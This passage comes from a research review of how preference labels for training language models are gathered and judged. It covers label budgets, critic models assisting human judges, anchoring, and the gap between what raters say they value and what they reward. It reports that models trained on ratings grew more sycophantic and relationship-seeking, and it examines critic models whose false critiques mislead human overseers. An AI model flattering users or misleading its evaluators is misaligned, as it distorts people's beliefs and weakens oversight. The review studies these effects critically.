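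Active selection did help in one fragile case that Oh and colleagues tested. When they trained Gemma-2B to be harmless with randomly chosen pairs, some runs collapsed, and the model's accuracy on standard tests fell by about 10 to 12 points on average. With active selection, accuracy barely changed. Win rates didn't improve meaningfully, so the benefit was stability.

The last row of the table is the most useful for planning a budget. Its rule uses no judgments and simply assumes that the larger Qwen model wrote the better answer, yet it gave the best fine-tuning result. So with DPO, much of the benefit of large-gap pairs seems to come from the contrast between the texts and little from anyone's judgment of them. A team that wants such pairs can generate a strong and a weak answer and save its human labels for closer comparisons. However, the rule produced by far the worst reward model and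 did much less well with two other training methods.

In both experiments, the labels came from language models and reward models rather than human annotators, who tire and take longer over close calls. On current evidence, pairs with large gaps look best for fine-tuning when the answers vary widely in quality. For reward models, the advantage over random pairs is modest, and when all the answers come from one model, random selection is a sensible default.

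### True labels or preferences

Sometimes a person can either give an item an exact score or say which of two machine-generated scores is closer to the truth. The comparison is usually cheaper but provides less information. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) introduces Preference-Calibrated Active Learning (PCAL), a method for dividing a budget between exact scores and comparisons.

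Suppose two models rate the politeness of a message as 12 and 18 on a scale from 1 to 25. If an annotator says that 12 is closer to the true score, the true score must be below their midpoint, 15, but it could be 14 or 3.

PCAL works as follows.

1. The team starts with a small set of items that already have true labels.
2. From these, the program estimates how much each kind of label would reduce the variance of the final estimate, given an item's features and its two machine scores.
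3. It gives every other item three probabilities: of getting a true label, of getting only a preference, and of getting neither. It chooses them to minimise the variance within the budget.
4. It assigns the items at random with these probabilities, and the team buys the labels.
5. The final estimate combines all the data, and gives more weight to items that were unlikely to get a true label.

Dong and colleagues prove that some true labels are necessary. As their share approaches zero, the variance of the estimate grows without limit, unless the preferences already contain all the relevant information the true labels would add. In the politeness example, if both models rate every message far too high, annotators will keep choosing the lower score, but we can't tell from their choices how much too high that score is.

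Whether to buy any preferences depends on price. For the simpler version of PCAL, which ignores the features of individual items, they show that preferences belong in the best mix if

price of a true label / price of a preference > information from a true label / information from a preference

Here "information" means the uncertainty a label removes beyond what the machine scores already explain. Suppose the plausible true scores for a message follow a bell curve, and the goal is to estimate average politeness. If the midpoint between the machine scores lies at the centre of the curve, a preference removes about 64% of the remaining variance, so preferences are worth buying once a true label costs more than 1.6 times as much as a preference. If the midpoint lies two standard deviations from the centre, because both models make the same mistake, a preference removes only 13%. Preferences are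 then sure to be worth buying only if a true label costs at least 7.6 times as much.

Dong and colleagues tested PCAL on 5,512 online requests with human politeness scores, estimating how politeness relates to hedging words such as "maybe". PCAL gave clearly narrower confidence intervals than spending the whole budget on true labels, and they contained the correct value about as often as they should. But the researchers calculated the preferences from the human scores, so the preferences contained no errors of their own. They also assumed that a true label cost 20 to 200 times as much as a preference. That seems high for politeness, since an annotator has to read the same message either way, but it might be realistic where finding the true label requires a medical test or a long investigation.

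The budget also excluded the 1,000 true labels that PCAL used to plan the split, and the final estimate didn't use them. A team that had already paid for that many labels would want to use them in the estimate. The experiment supports mixing the two kinds of label when their prices differ that much, but it provides little evidence about how often they do.

### Whose labels to buy

The mix of labels that best estimates the average can still measure some people's preferences badly. Suppose a tenth of users belong to a minority whose tastes may differ from everyone else's. A team buys 500 labels to estimate the win rate in each group and the overall win rate, which weights each group by its share of users. The table shows the standard errors when win rates are near 50%.

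| Labels from majority and minority | Majority | Minority | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 and 50 | 2.4 points | 7.1 points | 2.2 points |
| 350 and 150 | 2.7 points | 4.1 points | 2.4 points |
| 250 and 250 | 3.2 points | 3.2 points | 2.9 points |

Moving 100 labels to the minority group cuts the standard error of that group's estimate by 3 points and raises the overall standard error by only 0.2 points. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the team cares about each group.

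With machine labels, the question becomes whose preferences the machine predicts worst. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, study a model that reads a profile of each person and predicts which answers that person would prefer. Human labels replace a limited number of its predictions. Their method, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA), chooses the next label by multiplying three numbers:

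- the expected error in the machine's prediction, which the human label would remove
- the weight that the team gives to this person, which might be doubled for a group that the product is meant to serve
- a factor that grows as the person's current labels get worse

WAPA estimates the error before buying the label by comparing the prediction with the average prediction of several larger models. If the machine gives an answer a 90% chance of winning and the larger models average 40%, the expected squared error is 0.4 × 0.1² + 0.6 × 0.9² = 0.49. If the larger models also average 90%, it is 0.09.

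The third factor depends on how strongly the team wants to help people whose preferences the machine predicts poorly. Ding and colleagues score the quality of each person's labels from 0 to 1. In their main setting for reducing inequality, the factor is (quality + 0.5)^(−6). A label for someone at 0.6 counts about four times as much as an equally useful label for someone at 0.9. If the exponent is zero, the factor has no effect, and WAPA optimizes only the average.

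The models were trained on data from four regions, with human labels on 20% of the comparisons, double weight for a chosen tenth of the people, and this inequality setting. They closed 75% to 86% of the gap in predicting preferences between a model trained only on machine labels and one trained only on true labels. The people were invented characters with synthetic preferences, so the figure doesn't show how well the method would work with a real population.

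The error estimates are also a weak point. If all the models misjudge a group in the same way, the larger models will agree with the mistaken predictions, and WAPA will buy few labels from that group, where human labels are most needed. Before relying on those estimates, a team could buy a small random sample of labels from every group and measure the machine's errors directly.

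## Machine help for the person who judges

In assisted judgment, unlike in routing, a person decides every case, but a machine changes what that person sees while judging. The table shows four forms of help applied to the earlier pair of answers about South Africa's president, one naming Jacob Zuma and the other Cyril Ramaphosa.

| Form of help | What the person might see |
|---|---|
| Splitting answers into claims | "The president is Jacob Zuma" beside "The president is Cyril Ramaphosa" |
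| Pointing out flaws | "Zuma left office in 2018" |
| Showing evidence | A government web page that names the president |
| Proposing a verdict | "The second answer is better" |

A person judging claims has to find out facts such as who is president, unless they are shown a proposed verdict, which they can accept with one click. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that people and assistants work best together when they have complementary strengths.

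### DxHF: answers split into claims

To compare two long answers, a reader has to remember the points in one while reading the other. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface that makes this easier. GPT-4 splits each sentence into claims that each contain one piece of information, keeping the original words where possible. For example, "He has written and directed two short films" becomes one claim about writing and one about directing. The two answers' claims appear in facing lists. A second model scores each claim's relevance to the conversation, and the interface shows less relevant claims in lighter grey. Lines connect similar claims across the lists, and hovering over a claim highlights the claims connected to it. The reader can still read the full answers.

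The study had 160 participants, all native English speakers recruited through Prolific. Each chose the more helpful answer in five pairs using DxHF and in five using an ordinary side-by-side view. The pairs came from HH-RLHF, excluding those with short answers, answers of very different lengths or specialist topics. A choice counted as accurate if it matched the dataset's human label. DxHF raised accuracy from 61.6% to 66.3% and added 18 seconds per comparison on average. Among the 138 participants who weren't fully certain of their choices, accuracy rose by 6.4 points.

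A DxHF label is worth about two ordinary ones by the earlier formula for more accurate raters, which assumes random errors. The extra time would then be worthwhile if an ordinary comparison takes more than about 18 seconds. But the gain in accuracy is uncertain (p = 0.03), and the study used only ten pairs.

In a smaller test with 36 people, accuracy was 66.7% with the full interface, 65.7% without the links and 63% without the shading. Each figure comes from 108 comparisons and has a standard error of more than four points, so we can't tell which feature helped.

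Shi, Cheng and colleagues think DxHF is poorly suited to judging tone, style or coherence, and one participant warned that readers could lose their overall impression of the text. The shading could also cause systematic errors. If the relevance model fades a caveat that makes one answer safer, many annotators may miss it.

### A dashboard for comparing groups

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a dashboard for people training simulated robots. A program groups the robot's recorded movements by similarity and displays them as a circular tree. The user picks two branches, watches both groups of videos, moves any that seem misplaced, and says which group is closer to the desired behaviour. Grey lines on the tree mark suggested comparisons, and coloured lines mark those already made.

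In simulations of six robotics tasks, policies trained this way earned 69% more reward than those trained on single pairs. In a separate evaluation, experts gave 87% more preferences with the dashboard. *Better AI models by incorporating user feedback into training*, a news item from the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence, reports that the robots improved by up to 60% and notes that there were few test subjects. The subjects found the dashboard more efficient than ordinary comparisons but harder to use.

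The 87% more preferences don't necessarily provide 87% more information, because one verdict on two groups covers many pairs, and a single mistake can mislabel many of them. The method also relies on people taking in several short videos at a glance, which they can't do with several long answers.

### Written critiques, 2022 to 2024

Models that point out flaws were first tested on summaries. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to find as many flaws as they could in a summary of a long text. People found about 50% more flaws when they had eight machine-written critiques to adopt, edit or ignore, although the largest increase was in minor flaws.

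To check whether the extra faults were real, some labelers wrote misleading summaries, each with a subtle flaw. Other people found the planted flaw 45% of the time with machine help and 27% without it. The labelers who wrote the summaries considered 71% of the assisted critiques valid, and 73% of the unassisted ones. But people with help wrote more critiques, so valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96. These figures imply that invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to about 0.39.

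*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) introduced CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise code. To produce training data with known faults, contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and ranked critiques of the altered programs. CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, though they typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. It also reported more bugs that didn't exist, and longer critiques tended to report more bugs of both kinds, real and imaginary.

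Some contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. They wrote more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone, and raised fewer false alarms than CriticGPT did. But their critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's, so the contractors helped mainly by removing bad comments.

CriticGPT also examined ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases lowered the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison exaggerates how much critiques help people notice problems, because CriticGPT had also selected the answers most likely to have problems. Some reviewers may also have accepted false criticisms. McAleese and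 colleagues didn't train a model on the assisted labels, and they warned that critics could add consistent new biases to such labels.

### Feedback in words

A person can also describe a fault and have a machine fix it. *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a training method.

1. A model writes a program, and automatic tests show that it fails. For example, a function should add every other number in a list but adds them all.
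2. A person explains the fault: the program should select every second number before adding.
3. Another model rewrites the program using this explanation.
4. If the rewrite passes the tests, it becomes a training example for the original model.

After this training, a model with 6.1 billion parameters solved 36% of 100 basic programming problems on its first attempt, up from 26%. When trained on the dataset's own solutions instead, it solved 22%. The method also worked better than training on human repairs. In tests on summaries, with up to 5,000 pieces of feedback, it did at least as well as training on human-written summaries.

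Unlike a preference label, a comment records why an output was bad. But the machine has to interpret the comment, and it writes all the text that the trained model learns to imitate. Automatic tests can reject a program that doesn't fix the fault, but there is no such test for a summary, so someone may need to check that the rewrite fixes the fault without adding another.

### A wrong critique of a correct answer

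The main argument for assistance is that it lets people judge outputs they couldn't assess alone. The argument holds only if checking a criticism is easier than finding one. A reviewer might need an hour to find an input that crashes a program, but only seconds to run the program on that input once a critic model has identified it. People could then train a critic on easy tasks, where they can tell whether its criticisms are right, and use it to help them judge harder ones.

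This works well when the criticism is true. But suppose a summary correctly says that a company's loss fell last year, and a critic confidently objects that it rose from £4 million to £6 million, quoting the annual report. The quotation is genuine but refers to a single division. To reject the objection, the reader has to understand the accounts well enough to notice this, which is the work the critic was supposed to save. The example of the crashing program has a similar limit, because a single input can prove that a program crashes but not that it never does.

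Whether critiques help overall therefore depends on how often people accept false ones. Suppose that 10 of 100 answers are flawed, and that a person working alone finds 4 of the 10 and wrongly faults none of the others, making 6 errors. A critic objects to 9 of the flawed answers and to 18 of the 90 correct ones. If the person accepts every valid objection and a share x of the false ones, the number of errors is

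1 + 18x.

This is below 6 only if x is less than 28%. If the answers improve so that only 2 in 100 are flawed, and the critic's and the person's error rates stay the same, the limit falls to about 5%, because nearly all the objections are then false. A team might accept a higher x if missing a flaw is much worse than rejecting a good answer.

Every summary in the test with planted flaws was flawed, so the test couldn't measure whether critiques mislead people about good summaries. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't distinguish a valid critique of a poor answer from a misleading critique of a good one when no flaws had been planted.

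### Assisted people against either alone

Two newer studies tested whether people with machine help do better than either people or the machine alone. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. The assistant in their study searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence by how often the runs agreed.

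On the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, the machine was right 60.5% of the time and unassisted individuals 69.3%. People who saw only the search results and quoted evidence reached 73.3%. Adding the machine's reasoning and verdict removed the benefit. People who saw these did better when the machine was right, but worse than unassisted people when it was wrong.

Across all 1,918 sentences, the machine alone scored 87.7%. Replacing its verdicts on the 280 doubtful sentences with majority votes from unassisted people raised the score to 89.3%, and using votes from people who saw the evidence raised it to 91.3%. Part of the difference between the two groups may come from practice, since the unassisted votes were collected earlier from the same pool of raters. In a later round, votes from unassisted people brought the combined score to 90.3%, and showing people the evidence no longer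 helped significantly. Showing them the machine's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) ran a broader test with 416 raters and 3,957 items, including factual questions, deceptive answers and unsafe plans by AI agents. In one condition, Claude Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers with reasons, in random order. In another, Gemini divided the task into parts and filled in those it was confident about. The table gives the accuracy of votes by three raters. Gemini's own overall accuracy is derived from other figures in the paper.

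| | Candidates from Sonnet | Parts filled in by Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted people | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Assisted people | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Machine alone | 65.3% | about 63% |
| Unassisted people, where the machine was wrong | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| Assisted people, where the machine was wrong | 20.6% | 21.8% |

People with Gemini's help did slightly better than people or Gemini alone, but people with Sonnet's help did worse than people or Sonnet alone. In both conditions, people corrected far fewer of the machine's mistakes than people working without help. Someone who always knew whether to trust Sonnet or the people could have reached 78% accuracy when the people worked without help, but only about 72% when they saw Sonnet's candidates.

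Shi, Christ and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational, so the help may not have caused all of the difference. The assistants also had no web search, while the machines they were compared with had it on two of the datasets. Still, the findings of the two studies are consistent. Evidence without a verdict helped people on items where they were already better than the machine, while ready-made answers made people's mistakes more like the machine's.

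### Anchoring and lost independence

Anchoring is the tendency for a judgment to move towards something the judge has already seen. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment with 410 annotators, two models and two datasets of subjective tasks. Seeing a model's suggested labels made people more confident but no faster, and shifted their labels towards the model's. When the researchers scored the models against these labels, F1 for some categories was as much as 0.56 higher than when they used labels from people who had worked without suggestions.

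A label made with a machine's help is therefore a poor check on that machine. In the earlier win-rate example, people preferred model A in 55% of 500 pairs, while the judge picked A in 61%. Suppose the annotators had seen the judge's verdicts first and adopted them on a random half of the pairs. The table repeats the correction with the best weight λ.

| | Unassisted labels | Anchored labels |
|---|---|---|
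| People's preference for A in the 500 pairs | 55% | 58% |
| Agreement with the judge | 80% | 90% |
| Corrected win rate | 55.6% | 58.8% |
| 95% interval | 52.0–59.1% | 56.0–61.5% |
| Apparent worth in human labels | 755 | about 1,250 |

The correction now misses half of the judge's bias because the human labels also contain that half. The result also looks more precise, but its interval excludes the 55% that people gave when they judged alone.

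Anchoring also inflates agreement between people. Under the earlier assumptions, two independent annotators agree on 74.5% of pairs. If each adopts the judge's verdict on a random half of the pairs, they agree on about 84%, which a team could mistake for more careful work. Hiding the verdict reduces the problem but may not remove it, because the machine still selects which evidence or flaws people see.

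### Keeping some labels independent

One remedy is to record the person's verdict before showing them the critique or evidence, then let them revise it. A team can use the first verdict to correct a machine judge and the revised verdict for training. On items with known answers, comparing the two verdicts shows how often the help fixed a mistake and how often it caused one. Jain and colleagues and Shi, Christ and colleagues cite earlier research that supports this approach, but neither group tested it in these experiments.

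A drawback of asking people for a verdict both before and after they see a machine's critique is that they have to consider each item twice. They may also rush the first verdict if they know help is coming. Someone who has read hundreds of critiques may start to judge like the critic even before seeing the next one.

The other remedy is to withhold help on a random share of items, preferably giving some of them to people who have never used the assistant. A team that needs 5,000 labels might collect 500 this way, then treat the assisted labels like machine labels and use the unassisted ones to correct them. The share has to be random because annotators who choose when to use help will probably use it on the hardest items.

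The unassisted verdict is the natural standard for matters of taste, but for matters of fact it may be less accurate than the assisted one, since help is meant to reveal what people miss. A gap between assisted and unassisted labels on factual questions therefore shows that the help changes verdicts, but not whether it improves them. To find out, a team can include items with known answers, among them correct answers paired with deliberately false critiques. The share of those critiques that people accept estimates x. If 10% of the real answers are flawed and the other rates match the earlier example, a share above 28% means that the critic causes more errors than it prevents.

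## What people say they value and what their ratings reward

Even an unassisted verdict records only which answer a person preferred. Researchers can ask people which properties of the answer mattered or infer them from people's choices, but the two methods often give different results.

An attribute is any property of an output that may affect preference, such as accuracy, length or warmth. Its stated weight is how much a person says it matters, and its revealed weight is how closely the person's ratings or choices follow it. Suppose someone filling in a questionnaire scores accuracy at 95 out of 100 and length at 20, but then rates long answers well above short ones, regardless of accuracy. For this person, length has a low stated weight and a high revealed weight.

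A revealed weight is only an association. Longer answers usually contain more information, so a person who rewards information will also seem to reward length. Separating the two requires experiments that change one feature at a time, which the next section covers.

### The lens model

Stated and revealed weights can differ even when people fully understand their own tastes. The lens model, which the psychologist Kenneth Hammond applied to human judgment in 1955, explains how. A reader has to infer whether an answer is informative from visible cues, such as its length or the number of examples, and then judges the answer by that inferred quality.

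Suppose that every extra 50 words makes an answer seem 4 points more informative, and that each of those points adds half a point to the reader's rating. Length then has a revealed weight of 2 points per 50 words, even though the reader cares only about informativeness and truthfully says so when asked. A researcher who measures informativeness by counting how many numbers each answer contains may find that the reader doesn't reward it, and wrongly conclude that the reader doesn't know what they value.

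### The PRISM ratings

PRISM, the source of the earlier example about South Africa's president, contains both kinds of weight for the same people. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected it in late 2023 (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). Participants first used sliders to show how important they found attributes such as being "factual and informative". They then held about six conversations each, some on any subject and others about their values or a controversial topic. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as 1 to 100. Afterwards, participants rated their favourite answer on the same attributes and scored how much each attribute mattered in choosing it.

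Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed 29,347 of these opening answers, which 21 models wrote for 1,396 participants. They estimated revealed weights with this equation:

rating = conversation's average + sum of (weight × feature) + effect of model + effect of screen position + error

The equation compares answers to the same prompt by the same person, so a generous rater or an easy question can't distort the weights. Several of the features were not in the survey, and one of these, length, had the largest weight. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others in its conversation scored 5.56 points higher. Lists and headings added 1.93 points per standard deviation, while refusals and phrases such as "as an AI" subtracted 2.14.

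These weights are small compared with the spread of ratings within a conversation, which was typically 52 points. The model's identity and the answer's position on screen explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within conversations, and adding all twelve text features raised this to 25.6%. People's preferences therefore depended mostly on things the features didn't capture, such as whether the answer was right.

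The answers were also short, with a median of 57 words in the reanalysis. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues had told the models to stay within 50 words, partly to stop length from influencing preferences. Length still mattered a good deal, but we can't tell from these data whether people would reward extra length in an answer that already fills a page.

### Three measures of one attribute

Chen and colleagues next asked whether people reward the attributes they call important. The result depended on how the researchers measured the seven attributes. They began with a text measure for each one.

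| Attribute | Average stated weight (0–100) | Text measure | Revealed weight of text measure (points) | Association with perceived attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and relevant | 90 | Similarity to the prompt | 3.69 | 0.01 |
| Factual and informative | 89 | Numbers and capitalised words | −0.51 | 0.01 |
| Well written and coherent | 87 | Few cut-off or repeated passages | 1.58 | 0.09 |
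| Safe | 81 | Phrases that urge caution | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Covers several viewpoints | 76 | Phrases such as "others argue" | 0.65 | 0.08 |
| Creative | 70 | Varied vocabulary | −0.07 | 0.01 |
| Reflects my values | 54 | Similarity to the person's self-description | 0.83 | 0.02 |

With these measures, people's stated priorities barely predicted their ratings. When an attribute was one standard deviation higher among a person's priorities, the revealed weight of its text measure rose by an average of 0.09 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

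A likely reason is that most of the text measures barely tracked participants' own opinion of the answers they chose, as the near-zero figures in the last column show. An answer that named Jacob Zuma as president and listed the dates of his terms would contain plenty of numbers and capital letters but still be wrong, so someone who values accuracy would have no reason to reward it.

The researchers then replaced the text measures with other people's perceptions. They averaged the attribute ratings that half of the participants had given each model's answers, and used these averages to analyse how the other half rated the same model. They also tried the mixture of all twelve text features that best predicted people's perceptions. In an analysis with all three measures, the same step up in a person's priorities raised the revealed weight by 0.00 points for the text measures, 0.33 for the mixture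 and 0.85 for other people's perceptions. So people who gave high priority to factual answers did tend to favour the models that others found factual.

The models' general quality can't explain the whole result, even though people's perceptions of the 21 models were highly correlated across attributes (0.92 on average). When Chen and colleagues deliberately matched each priority with the wrong attribute, the effect disappeared, averaging −0.06 points compared with 0.93 for the right attribute in the same kind of analysis.

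It is harder to rule out that the perceptions did better partly because they were less noisy. Each perception averages many people's opinions of a model, while a text measure describes a single answer. The perceptions also cover only answers that somebody had already chosen as best.

### Explanations for the gap

Stated and revealed weights may be weakly linked because people don't know what drives their judgments. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often explain their choices with plausible theories instead of observing the real causes. PRISM provides some evidence against this, at least for length. Participants could comment freely on each conversation, and those who asked for shorter answers when commenting on their other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings. The researchers estimated that someone who did so in half of those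 conversations would have a length weight about 3 points lower than someone who never did, a large difference when the average is 5.56. The link held when they used only comments written before the conversation in question.

The comments are a rough measure. The program that searched them found only about a fifth of the requests a human coder would have found, and about a quarter of what it flagged was wrong. Requests were also not clearly linked to ratings in the conversation where people made them. Still, once the analysis included the comments, the abstract priorities from the survey added no detectable information about the length weight, unless those priorities were scored by absolute rather than relative importance.

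The reasons participants gave for their choices are more ambiguous. These reasons closely followed how participants perceived the answer (a standardised association of 0.55) but hardly followed its measured features (0.03 for the matching text measure and 0.05 for length). Participants may have reported their perceptions accurately without noticing the cues behind them. But they gave their reasons and perceptions together, after choosing the answer, so they may have been justifying the choice.

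A second explanation is that the measures don't match what people mean. The comparison of text measures with participants' perceptions supports this, and so do the cues participants seemed to use. They saw longer answers as more factual and as covering more viewpoints, and answers with lists as more helpful, though the survey's wording mentioned neither length nor lists.

How people rate responses also depends on context. The length weight was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics than in those where people could choose any subject, and it rose with the length of the prompt. People penalised refusals less on controversial topics, perhaps because they found some of them reasonable. When people say that detail matters "in general", they are averaging over situations that may not resemble their later conversations.

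Mismatched measures and context explain much of the gap between what people say they value and what their ratings reward, but people may also misjudge their own preferences. Nobody asked participants beforehand how much length or formatting mattered to them. Comparing their answers to that question with their ratings would test self-knowledge much more fairly than asking about "helpfulness" and counting words.

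### How much people differ

The average weights hide real differences in taste. After adjusting for how widely each person spreads their ratings, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 across people. If the weights follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people have a weight between 0.06 and 0.40, and about 9% have a negative weight, meaning they prefer shorter answers. Chen and colleagues also found stable differences in how people weigh refusals, coherence, lists, and the density of numbers and names. This evidence depends on the assumptions of their statistical model, because a method with fewer assumptions was too imprecise to confirm the differences for length.

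Identifying which people have which tastes is much harder. When the researchers estimated each person's weights separately from two random halves of their conversations, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. Stable tastes could produce a correlation this low, because three conversations contain so little information. In simulations where people had stable tastes that differed by the estimated amount, the correlations were at most 0.044. By the usual formula for how reliability grows with more data, raising a correlation of 0.044 to 0.5 would take about 65 conversations in each half, though a better estimation method might need fewer.

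Personal information therefore did little to predict which of two answers someone would rate higher. A simple model with the same weights for everybody was right on 65.8% of pairs.

| Change to the simple model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Add the person's comments in other conversations | +0.13 |
| Add the person's record of liking particular models | +0.13 |
| Add the person's stated priorities | −0.23 |
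| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| Use a more flexible model, still the same for everybody | +1.11 |

In 10,000 pairs, the better shared model would correct about 111 predictions, compared with about 13 for the best personal information. The gain from comments is barely distinguishable from zero. Demographic details made predictions worse, but a team may still want to buy labels from different groups to measure each group's average preference.

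More data per person may reveal clearer differences. In *LiteraryTaste*, a 2025 study that Chen and colleagues discuss, 60 readers each chose one text from each of 100 pairs of creative texts, but their stated preferences were still of limited use in modelling their choices. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) grouped readers of creative writing by the textual features that best predicted their preferences. It found two groups with different priorities, so a single average for fiction may describe neither group well. Most literary critics fell into the same group.

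Some apparent differences come from raters being inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found 44 cases in PRISM where a participant rated an identical answer to an identical prompt twice and gave scores 15 to 90 points apart. The search included only gaps of at least 15 points, so it shows that gaps this large occur but not how often.

### PRISM-X

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested personalisation directly by bringing back 530 of the original participants in 2025, two years after they had given their ratings. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which:

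- Llama 3.1 8B, an existing model with no further training
- the same model trained on everyone's PRISM ratings together
- a personalised version, which also learned a short numerical code for each participant from that person's ratings
- a Llama model with a description of the participant in its instructions

After the conversations, people rated the personalised version 5.8 points higher than the original on a 100-point scale, and the version trained on everyone's ratings 4.3 points higher. Most of the gain therefore came from shared preferences, and personalisation added about 1.5 points. The model given only a description scored 3.6 points below the original, largely because it wrote shorter answers. The small gain from personalisation agrees with the small gains in the reanalysis, but it isn't independent of them, because the personalised model learned from the same few conversations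 per person.

Participants' views hadn't obviously changed since 2023. When they reread what they had written that year about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences.

Length again explains part of the models' success. Each extra 100 characters in the first answer multiplied its odds of being a participant's favourite by 1.57. The two trained models wrote about 50 characters more than the original, which by that estimate would raise their odds by about 25%. The actual increases were 31% for the model trained on everyone's ratings and 46% for the personalised one.

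The researchers also had GPT-5.4 score every model's conversations from 1 to 10 on four traits. The table shows how much the trained models differed from the other two, and how ratings varied with each trait, with length and the other traits held constant.

| Trait | Difference in trained models | Rating points per point of trait |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity (concrete, tailored content) | +0.46 | 4.88 |
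| Sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) | +0.50 | 2.25 |
| Relationship-seeking (acting as a friend, not a tool) | +0.63 | 1.11 |
| Opinionatedness | −0.11 | no detectable effect |

If the associations are causal, multiplying the two columns roughly estimates each trait's contribution. Specificity would add about 2.2 points, sycophancy 1.1 and relationship-seeking 0.7. Most of the gain would come from a trait that is probably good for users. But Kirk, Liu and colleagues warn that the other two may harm people over weeks or months, which a rating at the end of a short conversation can't detect.

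The finding on sycophancy and the reanalysis of PRISM rest on different measures, which may be why they seem to conflict. In the reanalysis, phrases such as "great question" had a revealed weight of only 0.09 points. But a program that counts stock phrases will miss an answer that agrees with everything the user believes, while GPT-5.4 can recognise it. GPT-5.4 may also apply its own standard for what counts as excessive.

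In a parallel experiment, GPT-4o role-played each participant using their profile. It ranked the four models in the same order as people did overall, but predicted individual preferences poorly. When it read a participant's real conversations, it picked that person's favourite model 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 69% of the time. A newer model than GPT-4o might do better.

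### Warmth, compassion and curiosity

Several studies have measured other human-like traits, with results that depend on the setting and on what people were doing. Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment*, used a classifier made for online comments to estimate the probability that each PRISM answer showed traits such as compassion, curiosity or personal storytelling. When that probability rose by ten percentage points, their coefficients imply the following changes in an answer's score:

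| Trait of the answer | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and nuance | +13% |
| Compassion | +2% |
| Curiosity, such as a follow-up question | −2% |
| Personal stories | −6% |

The paper's figure of 24% for reasoning and nuance is a tenth of the effect of a rise from 0 to 100%, which overstates the effect of a small rise. The analysis also didn't account for length, so some of the apparent value of reasoning may come from the extra words it requires.

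Curiosity lowered an answer's average score but slightly raised its odds of being the favourite, so it's unclear from these data whether people like it. People who wanted an AI to reflect their values gave more weight to curiosity and less to reasoning than others did. Chen and colleagues found that people who considered this important also rewarded length less, which could be the same pattern measured another way.

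Compassion probably matters more in conversations about personal problems, but evidence about those conversations is limited. In *Language Model Council*, Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2024) had 102 people compare models' replies to interpersonal dilemmas, such as learning that a younger brother is being bullied. The paper reports that language-model judges favoured practical, clear and well-structured replies, but it doesn't analyse people's reasons for their choices. PRISM-X included conversations about emotional wellbeing, and the trained models kept their advantage there, but this doesn't show which traits people wanted.

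Warmth can also affect what people believe. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people searched for information with a chatbot that was warm in one version and not in another. They agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm, but warmth did not significantly increase their agreement with right answers. If raters respond in the same way, their labels will reward warmth most when the answer is wrong.

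### Confident answers and hidden errors

An assertive tone can hide errors too. In lens model terms, readers who can't check a claim may use the writer's confidence as a cue to its accuracy. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this with crowdworkers in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*. One group marked ten kinds of error in 900 texts, mostly written by language models, and another rated the texts' overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

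The researchers then told the models to write either cautiously or assertively, without showing these instructions to the crowdworkers. They checked a sample of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and they missed more in assertive answers. Assertive answers also received higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and quality.

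The comparison has some weaknesses. The cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, so the researchers had to exclude refusals when they compared error rates. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers, who knew what they were testing for, also acknowledge that their own checks weren't strictly unbiased.

In a related test, Hosking and colleagues showed people answers that belonged to a different prompt. People marked these as less factual than other answers, even though answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false. Their poor overall impression of the answers had apparently affected their judgment of factuality. This makes the PRISM results harder to interpret, because participants' perceptions of accuracy may also reflect how much they liked an answer.

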